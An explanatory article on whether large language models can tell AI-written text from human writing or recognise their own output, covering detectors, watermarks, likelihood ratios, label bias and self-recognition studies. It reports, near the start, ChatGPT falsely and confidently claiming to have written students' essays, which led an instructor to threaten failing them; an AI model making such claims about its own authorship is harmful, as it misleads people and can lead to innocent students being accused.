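# Self-detection of AI-generated text by large language models

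## What it means to ask a language model who wrote a text

Self-detection means pasting a text into a chat with a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and asking whether a machine wrote it or whether the model itself did. Teachers began doing this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because they suspected that students were handing in essays it had written. OpenAI has long told users to disregard the answers. Some researchers have since found that models can recognise their own writing, and others have found that the strongest current models detect AI text about as well as software built for the job.

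The best-known case dates from May 2023. An instructor in agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University-Commerce copied his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, Inside Higher Ed reported. ChatGPT answered yes, and he believed it. On Monday he told the class, all graduating seniors, that some of them would fail. The students protested, the story spread on Reddit, and on Wednesday the university issued a statement, according to *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media*, a report by the local public radio station KETR.

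Texas A&M University-Commerce said that no student failed the course or was kept from graduating because of the affair, although several news articles reported that the seniors had failed and temporarily lost their diplomas. Some students received a temporary "X", for incomplete, while they and the instructor worked out how much, if at all, AI had contributed to their essays. When it gave this account, the university had already cleared several students and issued their grades. One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others chose to write a new assignment. The suspicion therefore had some basis, but ChatGPT's "yes" answers did not help distinguish the student who had used it from those who had not.

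### Two questions that sound like one

People ask models both "Was this written by an AI?" and "Did you write this?" If someone pastes an essay written by Gemini into ChatGPT, the correct answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. To answer the second correctly, a model needs self-recognition, the ability to tell its own output from text written by people or other models. The word "you" is also ambiguous, because ChatGPT is a product and OpenAI keeps replacing the model inside it.

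The question of whether any AI wrote a text is also imprecise. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collected researchers' definitions of machine-generated text and found them broad and inconsistent. One definition includes any text that a machine has modified or extended, so an essay that a student wrote and a model polished would count. Most instructors would want to treat that essay differently from one that a model wrote from a one-line prompt.

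OpenAI's advice covers both questions. An earlier help page, OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?*, called the responses random, with "no basis in fact". OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which has the current wording, says that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" the answer to either question and that its answers are not reliable evidence of authorship. The change matters because an unreliable answer may still carry some information, while a random one carries none.

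### Why a model has no memory of what it wrote

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It takes in all the text so far, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. That token joins the text, and the computation starts again. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write a single step as

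yₜ ~ P(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, X)

where X is the prompt, Yₜ₋₁ is everything the model has written up to that point, and yₜ is the next token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) has a homely example. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is not, and a random number settles which of the likely words appears.

Generating a text does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The generation process also does not save the text for use in later conversations.

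The instructor gave ChatGPT a question followed by an essay, and the program computed a probable reply to that input. It generates a sentence such as "Yes, I wrote this" by sampling one token at a time, as it does any other sentence. The reply reads like a report from memory because people who say such things are usually remembering.

There are exceptions, but none would have helped him. If a model wrote the text earlier in the same conversation, the text is still part of its input. Some chat services also save a user's past conversations and let the model search them, but a teacher's account does not contain the students' chats. Model output also ends up in training data, as Wu and colleagues note, but mostly as ordinary web text with no label for the program that produced it.

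So any answer to either question must be inferred from the text itself, chiefly from its style. This may still be possible. Wu and colleagues gathered studies from ChatGPT's first year, which found that its prose was more organised, formal and wordy than human prose, but less emotional and with a smaller vocabulary. By 2026 Anthropic had named some newer habits, including frequent use of the word "quietly". A model might use such signs when asked about authorship, but only experiments can show whether it does.

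Users usually ask by zero-shot prompting, which means giving the model a task with no worked examples and no extra training. Most self-detection experiments use the same method.

### Other ways to trace a text

A likelihood method runs a text through a language model and records the probability the model gives each token, rather than asking the model who wrote it. Model-generated text tends to consist of high-probability tokens, while human writing has more unlikely ones. Geng and Poibeau list several such tools. GLTR (2019) colours each word by how highly a model ranked it. DetectGPT (2023) makes small changes to the text and checks how far its probability falls. Binoculars (2024) compares the token probabilities from two related models.

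Detection accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the text. In one benchmark that Geng and Poibeau cite, Binoculars reached an AUROC of at least 88% on the output of several models but only about 55% on Claude's. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A chat window normally doesn't show the token probabilities that Binoculars uses, so a teacher who asks a question there gets only the model's written answer.

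A trained detector, such as the commercial product Pangram, is a classifier that has learned only to distinguish human from AI text, using labelled examples. Detectors use the same kind of stylistic signs that a chatbot would have to rely on, but their makers can measure the errors and set the threshold for a verdict. Geng and Poibeau worry mainly that the training material tends to come from the most common and direct prompts, so it cannot represent everything a model may write. OpenAI tells educators that its own research did not show detectors to be reliable enough for judgments with lasting consequences for students.

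The closest thing to a real memory of what a model wrote is a search of its stored outputs. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposed that a provider store every text its model produces and encode each one as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. To check an essay, the provider encodes it the same way and finds the closest match in the store. An exact copy scores 1.0 and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. The provider sets the minimum score for a match. Lowering it catches more paraphrases but also flags more people who happened to write something similar.

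Such a search would answer "did you write this?" in the sense that the Texas instructor needed. But only the company that owns the model can run the search, and it would have to store the model's output for every user. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses the privacy concerns this raises.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that is added to a text as the model generates it and that a matching test can detect later. The "green list" scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is the easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software converts the preceding token into a number that seeds a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token,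 and the model samples the next token as usual. The bonus makes green tokens more likely where many words would do, but it makes no difference where one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

The test does not need the model. Anyone who knows the recipe can rebuild the lists token by token and count how often the text landed on green. The count then goes into the formula

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

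in which T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of those that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γT times by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that chance count, so z tells how many standard deviations the text lies above chance.

If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), a 200-token passage without the watermark would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A passage with 140 green tokens has z = 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which text without the watermark should exceed about three times in 100,000. A 200-token passage needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed it. In their trial on 200-token passages from a small open model, 98.4% of the watermarked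 passages exceeded the threshold. Most of the passages that fell short were predictable, typically ones where the model was reproducing human text it had memorised.

Several large services now watermark their text. Google DeepMind's system, SynthID-Text, has run in the Gemini app and website since May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*, the system draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and scores each using a secret key and the preceding tokens, without a list of favoured words. It then chooses among the candidates in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each match. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. In one of its settings, the scheme leaves the probability of any single response unchanged.

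The technique has spread because of a legal requirement. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text, and the table in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 Claude models, the oldest being Claude Opus 3. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone replying on Google's behalf first said that text from the Gemini API carries no watermark, then corrected the answer to say that it does.

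OpenAI uses its own watermarking method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company is switching it on for ChatGPT users in the EU and leaving it optional for developers elsewhere. On psychology texts, with a target of 1% false alarms, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed.

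An individual teacher still cannot run any of these tests on an essay. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 6 October 2026, but the site accepts only images, video and audio (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and educational organisations may apply for access. OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case.

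Even a positive result doesn't fully answer the teacher's question of who wrote the text. Each key can detect only one provider's watermark, and the watermark shows that the model chose the words, which is not quite the same as authorship. For example, a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it ends up with a fully watermarked text. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since the text may be short, heavily edited or written by another model.

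### How to score a verdict

The same few numbers describe how useful any detector is, whether it is a chatbot or a watermark test. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels AI, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels AI. Dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an "AI" verdict counts as evidence that a text is AI-written. At a ratio of 1, the verdict carries no information, because the detector flags human and AI texts equally often. The probability that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all those examined.

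Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 submitted essays, a base rate of 10%. OpenAI's figures for short passages are a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which give a likelihood ratio of 80. A test with these rates would flag 80 of the AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right. If models had written only 10 of the 1,000, the same test would flag 8 AI essays and about 10 human ones, and a flagged student would more likely than not be innocent.

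A chatbot that answers yes every time would catch all 100 AI essays among the first 1,000, but it would also wrongly flag the 900 that students wrote themselves. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so an essay it flags has a 10% probability of being AI-written, the same as before anyone asked. A model's tendency to give the same answer whatever the text is called label bias, and tests in 2023 found a good deal of it in chatbots, some toward yes and some toward no. A teacher who pastes in only the essays he suspects can't notice this bias. He would have to paste in some that he knows people wrote, say from a 2019 class, and count how often the answer is still yes.

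## The case that a chatbot's verdict is not evidence

OpenAI's warning about authorship is part of a help page on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound right. OpenAI lists invented quotations and citations there, and similarly warns that ChatGPT "may make up answers" when asked whether it wrote an essay. The model can also express high confidence in a wrong answer, so a firm "yes" is no more reliable than a hesitant one.

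OpenAI publishes no error rates with this advice. One argument that a teacher should give the answer no weight is that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Another is that the ratio varies so much with the model, the wording of the question and the kind of text that nobody knows its value for a given essay. Experiments since 2023 support both arguments, though not for every model.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in 2023

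*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that then ran ChatGPT. The AI texts came from TuringBench, a public collection of news-style articles by 19 generators, including GPT-1, one of the smaller ones with 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion. The human articles came from CNN and The Washington Post. GPT-3.5 judged test sets of about 2,000 articles, but GPT-4 judged only the first 500 of each because OpenAI limited the number of requests.

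The researchers began with a strict prompt that described the task and offered three answers: "generated by AI", "written by human" and "unsure". GPT-3.5 did not keep to the choices, and it misjudged texts it got right when asked more simply. They replaced that prompt with a plain question before each article: "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human". They then sorted the replies into human, AI and unclear.

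GPT-3.5 recognised fewer than half of the AI articles from most of the generators. It did best on GPT-1, identifying about 90% of its articles, and identified around 75% from a few other early systems. Within a family of generators, it generally missed more articles from larger models. It labelled only about 4% of the human articles as AI.

Those results are less damning than they look, because a detector that misses most AI texts can still be worth believing when it flags one. GPT-3.5 was about 22 times as likely to answer "AI" for a GPT-1 article as for a human one. For a generator whose articles it identified only 40% of the time, it would still be 10 times as likely.

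But teachers in 2023 were concerned about ChatGPT, not GPT-1. Bhattacharjee and Liu had GPT-3.5 write about 2,000 news articles from the headlines of real ones, then asked it to classify them. It labelled two as AI and more than half as human, and was uncertain about the rest. It therefore detected 0.1% of its own articles, while mislabelling about 4% of human articles as AI. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.025, meaning that an "AI" verdict was about forty times as likely for a human article as for one of GPT-3.5's own. The exact ratio depends on just two articles, but in this test an "AI" verdict was clearly evidence that a human had written the text.

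GPT-4 erred toward the opposite answer. It labelled 97–100% of the articles from the 19 generators as AI-written, but it also gave that label to over 95% of the human articles. It almost never answered that it was unsure. Its likelihood ratio on this collection was at most 100/95, or about 1.05. If models wrote 10% of a set of articles, a flag from GPT-4 would raise the probability that a given article was AI-written from 10% to at most 10.5%.

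| Model asked | Who wrote the AI articles | AI articles labelled AI | Human articles labelled AI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-1 | about 90% | about 4% | about 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.1% | about 4% | about 0.025 |
| GPT-4 | the 19 generators | 97–100% | over 95% | at most 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | about 38% | over 95% | at most 0.4 |

Bhattacharjee and Liu suggested that, because GPT-3.5 was good at recognising human text, a detection system could use it to identify that text and treat the rest as suspect. But GPT-3.5 did well on human text mostly because it tended to answer "human". It gave that answer for at most 96% of the human articles and for more than 50% of ChatGPT's, so a "human" verdict was less than twice as likely for a human article as for one of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had written half of a pile of articles, at least a third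 of those that GPT-3.5 passed as human would be ChatGPT's.

### Stray characters

Bhattacharjee and Liu found a separate problem with their GPT-4 figures. They also tested both models on human-written New York Times articles, IMDb film reviews and tweets. GPT-4 classified nearly all of the Times articles and film reviews as human and did very well on the tweets. Bhattacharjee and Liu noticed that the human articles in TuringBench are "noisy", with extra characters that were probably added by accident during collection. GPT-4 seems to have treated these characters as a sign of machine writing.

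That makes its near-perfect score on the 19 generators suspect as well, since the AI articles in the same collection may contain similar debris. Its detection rate fell to 38% on ChatGPT's articles, which the researchers had generated themselves. Either cleaner text or better writing would explain the fall.

GPT-4 has no single likelihood ratio for ChatGPT's articles, because the ratio depends on which human articles they are compared with. GPT-4 detected 38% of ChatGPT's articles. That gives a ratio of at most 0.4 against the human articles in TuringBench, which makes a flag evidence for a human author. The ratio is well above 1 against the Times articles, almost none of which GPT-4 flagged. GPT-4 arguably did better than its reputation, but a teacher would not know which comparison applied to a student's essay. The essay could contain stray characters, as TuringBench's human articles do,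 if the teacher had copied it out of a PDF, for instance.

### Label bias

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, give label bias as one reason researchers long dismissed zero-shot prompting for this task, although their own tests show that the strongest models of late 2026 do it well. The bias also affects questions that have nothing to do with authorship. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten open models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks with fixed answers such as yes/no or A/B/C, and found substantial label bias in nearly every setting.

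They measured it in two ways. One compares the accuracy on texts whose correct label is "yes" with the accuracy on texts whose correct label is "no", by dividing the standard deviation of the accuracies by their mean. With two labels and equally many texts of each kind, this comes to

|a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. It is 0 for a model that does equally well on both and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. With no worked examples or only two, every model that Reif and Schwartz tested averaged 0.6 or more. GPT-4's accuracies on TuringBench, about 98% on AI articles and at most 5% on human ones, give at least 0.9.

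The other measure uses the probabilities behind the answers:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̂(y) − 1/n|

Here n is the number of possible answers, p̂(y) is the average probability the model gives to answer y over a balanced set of texts, and the sum is over all answers. A model that gives "yes" an average probability of 55% and "no" 45% has a bias score of 0.05. Even with this low score, the model will answer "yes" every time if "yes" is slightly more probable for every text and it always picks the more probable answer.

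Bhattacharjee and Liu's other explanation for GPT-4's behaviour was that the model was getting worse. They relied on an analysis by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who had found that GPT-4 could identify prime numbers in March 2023 but mostly could not by June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In their view, neither model had lost an ability, because neither had been checking for divisors.

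Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested primes and composites together, and report in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time* that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. There may therefore also have been some real decline, but a model that gave the same answer every time would score about 51% on an even mix of primes and composites.

A chatbot's bias can flip between versions, which is worrying for anyone who asks it about essays. A careful teacher could test the chatbot on old essays that students certainly wrote and learn that it tends to answer "human". After an update he has not heard about, it may tend to answer "AI".

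### How the verdict can fail when the model has a signal

Label bias can make a model's answers useless even when the model has picked up a difference between the texts. Suppose a model gives "AI" a probability of 62% for every machine-written essay and 55% for every human one. Both exceed 50%, so it answers "AI" every time and its likelihood ratio is 1. Yet someone who could see the probabilities would sort every essay correctly by using a 60% threshold. The AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts, would be 100%.

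Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found that Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, tended to answer "no" when asked whether AI had written a text, whatever the text. They reversed the question to ask whether a human had written it, and subtracted the model's average preference for yes or no, which they estimated from 50 prompts. The AUROC rose from between 36% and 71% to about 81%. Subtracting a constant cannot change the order of the scores, so the improvement in ranking must have come from the new question or from other repairs to the set-up. The subtraction moves the scores back to where a cut-off at one half makes sense.

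Sometimes a biased model also can't tell human text from machine text. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B typically gave both kinds scores of about 0.75 to 0.80, and its AUROC was 52%, barely above chance. Baidya and colleagues' two models would look much the same to a user, since each keeps giving one answer. Even the best prompted model in their comparison, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 91%, while a trained detector scored 99.9% on the kind of text it was trained on.

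GPT-3.5's revisions also provided a usable signal. In *Beat LLMs at Their Own Game*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to revise each text and measured how similar the revision was to the original. They never asked it who wrote the text. GPT-3.5 tended to replace only a few words in machine text with synonyms, while it restructured long human sentences. Ranking texts by similarity gave an average AUROC of 90% over six datasets, from 76% on summaries of government reports to 99% on Reddit answers. When Bhattacharjee and Liu asked GPT-3.5 for a verdict, it labelled only two of its own 2,000 articles as AI, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different texts.

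A teacher could in principle use the same method. But Zhu and colleagues needed labelled texts to set the cut-off that turns a similarity score into a verdict. When they applied a cut-off set on one kind of text to other kinds, the average accuracy was between 70% and 83%. They also warn that the revisions may not differ enough when the texts are very short.

### Real students' work

News articles and Reddit answers differ from coursework. In an experiment from July 2026, researchers took students' answers from a programming course and had GPT-4o answer the same questions, sometimes telling it to pose as a student or make typing errors. They then asked a language model about each answer twice, once for a yes or no and once for the percentage likelihood that a model had written it.

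On the longer reflective pieces, the percentages separated students' work from GPT-4o's well, but the yes/no answers did not. Across most of the tasks, the yes/no answers missed AI-written work that had received a high percentage. The percentages could not serve as verdicts either, because the model gave high ones to students' work too. On one programming exercise, GPT-4o's code averaged 91% and the students' code 73%. The percentages ranked the programs decently, with GPT-4o's scoring higher in about 85% of random pairs of one program from each group. But for the students' code to average 73%, at least 46% of their programs must have scored above 50%, and a teacher who treated any score above 50% as a sign of AI use would have accused all of those students.

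The model did worse on one-sentence answers. Its yes/no answers flagged 66.7% of the students' sentences and 30.4% of GPT-4o's, a likelihood ratio of 0.46. In a batch of 1,000 with 100 from GPT-4o, it would flag about 30 GPT-4o sentences and about 600 student sentences. The percentages didn't help here either. When GPT-4o had put in errors such as "becoz", the genuine student answer got the higher percentage in about 80% of pairs. GPT-4o's answers were two to three times as long as the students', which a person comparing the two sets would soon notice, but the model was given one answer at a time.

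### Later models and other wordings

A verdict can be worthless even without label bias. For *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, Sebo (2025) took 100 medical papers from the year 2000, removed the abstracts and had ChatGPT-4.0 write new ones. He then showed it all 200 abstracts and asked it to rate each from 0 (definitely human-written) to 10 (definitely written by ChatGPT). It rated 49 of its own abstracts and 47 of the human ones as ChatGPT's. When he repeated the test, the counts were 44 and 39. The likelihood ratios are 1.04 and 1.13, close to GPT-4's on TuringBench, but here the model didn't lean strongly toward either answer.

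A different cut-off would not have helped here, because the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely, with a median of 4 for each in the first round. Only 66.5% of the abstracts got the same verdict in both rounds. ChatGPT never chose 5, the score for "unsure". Abstracts of this kind are short and follow a fixed form, which leaves little room for style. Sebo thinks that Caiado and Hahsler, who tested GPT-3.5 on short general essays in 2023, may have got the opposite result because their material was easier.

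The evidence hardest to reconcile with the sceptical view comes from GPT-4o. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested it on five sets of articles, each with 30 written by people and 30 by a model. Asked directly, GPT-4o caught all 30 of its own articles and wrongly flagged three of the 30 human ones in that set. This gives a likelihood ratio of 10, far above the 1 expected from random answers, and the ratio across all five sets was about the same.

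GPT-4o's verdicts still depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told it to reason before answering, it caught only 63% of those same articles and wrongly flagged one human article instead of three. Its detection rate on articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 93% to 33%. Reasoning made the model less likely to answer "AI", so a flag became somewhat stronger evidence and a clean result much weaker evidence. Whoever generated the text could also change the verdict by prompting for a human style. When asked directly, GPT-4o caught only two of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, which the researchers had prompted to sound human.

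Across all the articles, GPT-4o, when asked directly, detected 71% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-generated, those rates would produce 71 correct flags and 60 false ones. GPT-4o's "yes" was evidence by then, but a teacher who acted on it alone would have been wrong nearly half the time.

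## The case that models recognise their own writing

A model has no record of what it wrote, but it could still recognise its own work, as a person may recognise their handwriting on a note they have forgotten writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution".

In *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023), Caiado and Hahsler argued that a model should be good at recognising its own writing. Companies train their models on different data and fine-tune them differently, so each model's writing has its own artefacts. A trained detector has to learn those artefacts from examples every time a new model comes out. The model that wrote the text already has the function it used to calculate the probability of each next word, and can apply it to the text again to check whether it would probably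 have generated those words.

Caiado and Hahsler recognised one weakness in this argument. The prompt influenced every word of the essay, but a teacher who pastes in the essay doesn't have the prompt, so the model calculates different probabilities the second time. They did not discuss another weakness, which is that the argument shows that the model's calculations contain evidence of authorship, but not that this evidence affects the model's yes-or-no answer.

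### Fifty essays and fifty BBC passages

Caiado and Hahsler chose 50 topics and had ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each write a one-paragraph essay of about 250 words on every topic. Each model also paraphrased its own essays. The researchers took human-written passages on the same topics from recent BBC news. They then opened a new chat and asked each model whether a text matched "your text patterns and choice of words", with TRUE or FALSE as the possible answers.

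Bard correctly classified 94% of the texts, ChatGPT 83% and Claude 45%, which is no better than guessing. When paraphrases replaced the original essays, Bard scored 92%, ChatGPT dropped to 58% and Claude rose to 83%.

The paper doesn't list false positives, but they can be calculated from its other figures. ChatGPT labelled 45 of its essays (90%) as its own. Its precision, the share of the texts it labelled as its own that it had actually written, was 79%. It must therefore have labelled 57 texts as its own, 12 of which were BBC passages. The same calculation works for the other two models.

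| Model | Own essays claimed | Own paraphrases claimed | BBC passages claimed | Likelihood ratio, essays | Likelihood ratio, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 12 | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 3.75 | 1.7 |
| Claude | 2 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0.29 | 5.7 |

ChatGPT's answers were informative, but it claimed to have written almost a quarter of the BBC journalists' texts. At these rates, if it had written 100 of 1,000 essays, it would claim 90 of its own and 216 that it hadn't written.

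It is also doubtful that the test measured self-recognition, since a model could do well by telling machine text from human text in general. ZeroGPT, a detector that Caiado and Hahsler ran for comparison, was best at detecting Bard's essays and worst at detecting Claude's, the same pattern as when the models judged their own essays. ChatGPT identified 60% of Claude's essays as AI-written, while Claude identified only 4% of them as its own. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers worded the question differently when they asked about another model's text. ZeroGPT flagged very few of Claude's essays or paraphrases, but Claude claimed the paraphrases and not the essays. The researchers had no firm explanation for why Claude treated them differently.

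ChatGPT's result conflicts with Bhattacharjee and Liu's finding that GPT-3.5 recognised almost none of its own articles. One possible reason is that the studies asked different questions. Caiado and Hahsler asked about the model's own patterns and forced a choice, while Bhattacharjee and Liu asked whether a human or an AI had written the text and accepted unclear replies.

The two studies also used different kinds of text. Bhattacharjee and Liu used only news, but Caiado and Hahsler compared ChatGPT's essays with BBC news passages. The essays averaged 194 words and had no line breaks, whereas the BBC passages averaged 348 words and six line breaks, so a model could have separated the two sets by layout alone. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

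### Picking its own text or the best one

Later studies often showed the model two texts and asked which was its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 summarise news articles, then paired each summary with one of the same article by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked its own with 73.5% accuracy. All three models were most accurate when the other summary was by a person, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its own summaries from those of the two GPT models.

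The order of the summaries had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so they averaged each model's confidence over both orders. They also tried showing one summary at a time, which is closer to what a teacher does. GPT-4 then denied writing almost everything, including its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards claiming everything. Only GPT-4's confidence still distinguished its own summaries from others to any useful degree.

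*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different explanation for such results. It adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to let them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

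Some models beat chance, but others scored well below it, which guessing would not produce. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models consistently picked the answers of stronger ones. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer was better instead of who wrote it. They concluded that the models were choosing the answer they rated best. A strong model that does this will often pick its own answer without recognising it.

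This could account for some of GPT-4's success with summaries, and for Llama 2's failure. But it doesn't fit all of Panickssery and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 to find the source of the ability. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the web, while a chat model has also had post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Shown pairs of texts, the chat model picked out its own surprisingly well, partly because its texts were longer than people's. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text, but could hardly tell it from other chat models' text.

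They also showed the models one text at a time and measured how often "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after a human one. The chat model scored between 52% and 66% on four collections, while the base model scored about 50%, or chance, on all of them. This suggests that post-training gives a model some ability to recognise its own style. The scores only compare the probability of "yes" between texts, so they don't measure how often the model's yes-or-no answers were correct.

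They also found that the chat model's own text had much lower perplexity than human text in all four collections. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, so this result shows the familiarity that Caiado and Hahsler predicted. However, the model did not use that familiarity to identify its own text. Its answers were almost unrelated to perplexity, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

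### Ten models that mostly answered no

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked the same question of ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, which made two sets of 1,000. Every model then judged every text. Neither set contained human writing, so a model could not succeed just by noticing that a text was machine-made.

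When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on average for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Each had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%, and most models did answer "no" to nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to "yes" on the long texts, where the lowest score was 11.4%, close to the 10% that always answering "yes" would have scored.

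A model's answers can be informative even if it scores below 90%. A model that claimed 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others would be right only 76% of the time, but it would be twice as likely to claim a text it had written as one it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. The second task is stronger evidence against recognition. Bai and colleagues gave the models a list of all ten names and asked which had written each text. The models were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

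However, their guesses strongly favoured GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, much as Davidson and colleagues had found. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it had no information about its own release. It also attributed one text to Claude because the text used "not merely X but Y", a pattern that was actually typical of Gemini.

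St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain why these studies disagreed. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, with texts shown singly or in pairs. Accuracy varied widely with the format and the kind of text. They measured quality by the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Models easily recognised their own text when the other text came from a much lower-rated model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much higher-rated one.

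But the difference in ratings explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. The researchers also estimated how accurate each model would be against an equally rated one. With single texts pasted into the user's message, this estimate was above chance for 19 of 23 model configurations, so some self-recognition remains after allowing for quality. Accuracy was generally closer to chance on single texts than on pairs. The models also knew that half the texts were theirs, which a teacher could not tell them.

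### More certain, but no better at saying so

A model may respond differently to its own writing even when its answers don't show it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 0.69 nats. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06. Low entropy therefore means the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

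Five open chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held in both directions for every pair, one model writing more predictable text can't explain it. The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 did not show this difference.

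A model can recognise its own writing without a concept of authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model keeps an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is, and that its entropy falls after unsurprising tokens. A model's own text is mostly tokens it expected, so its entropy can keep falling as it reads.

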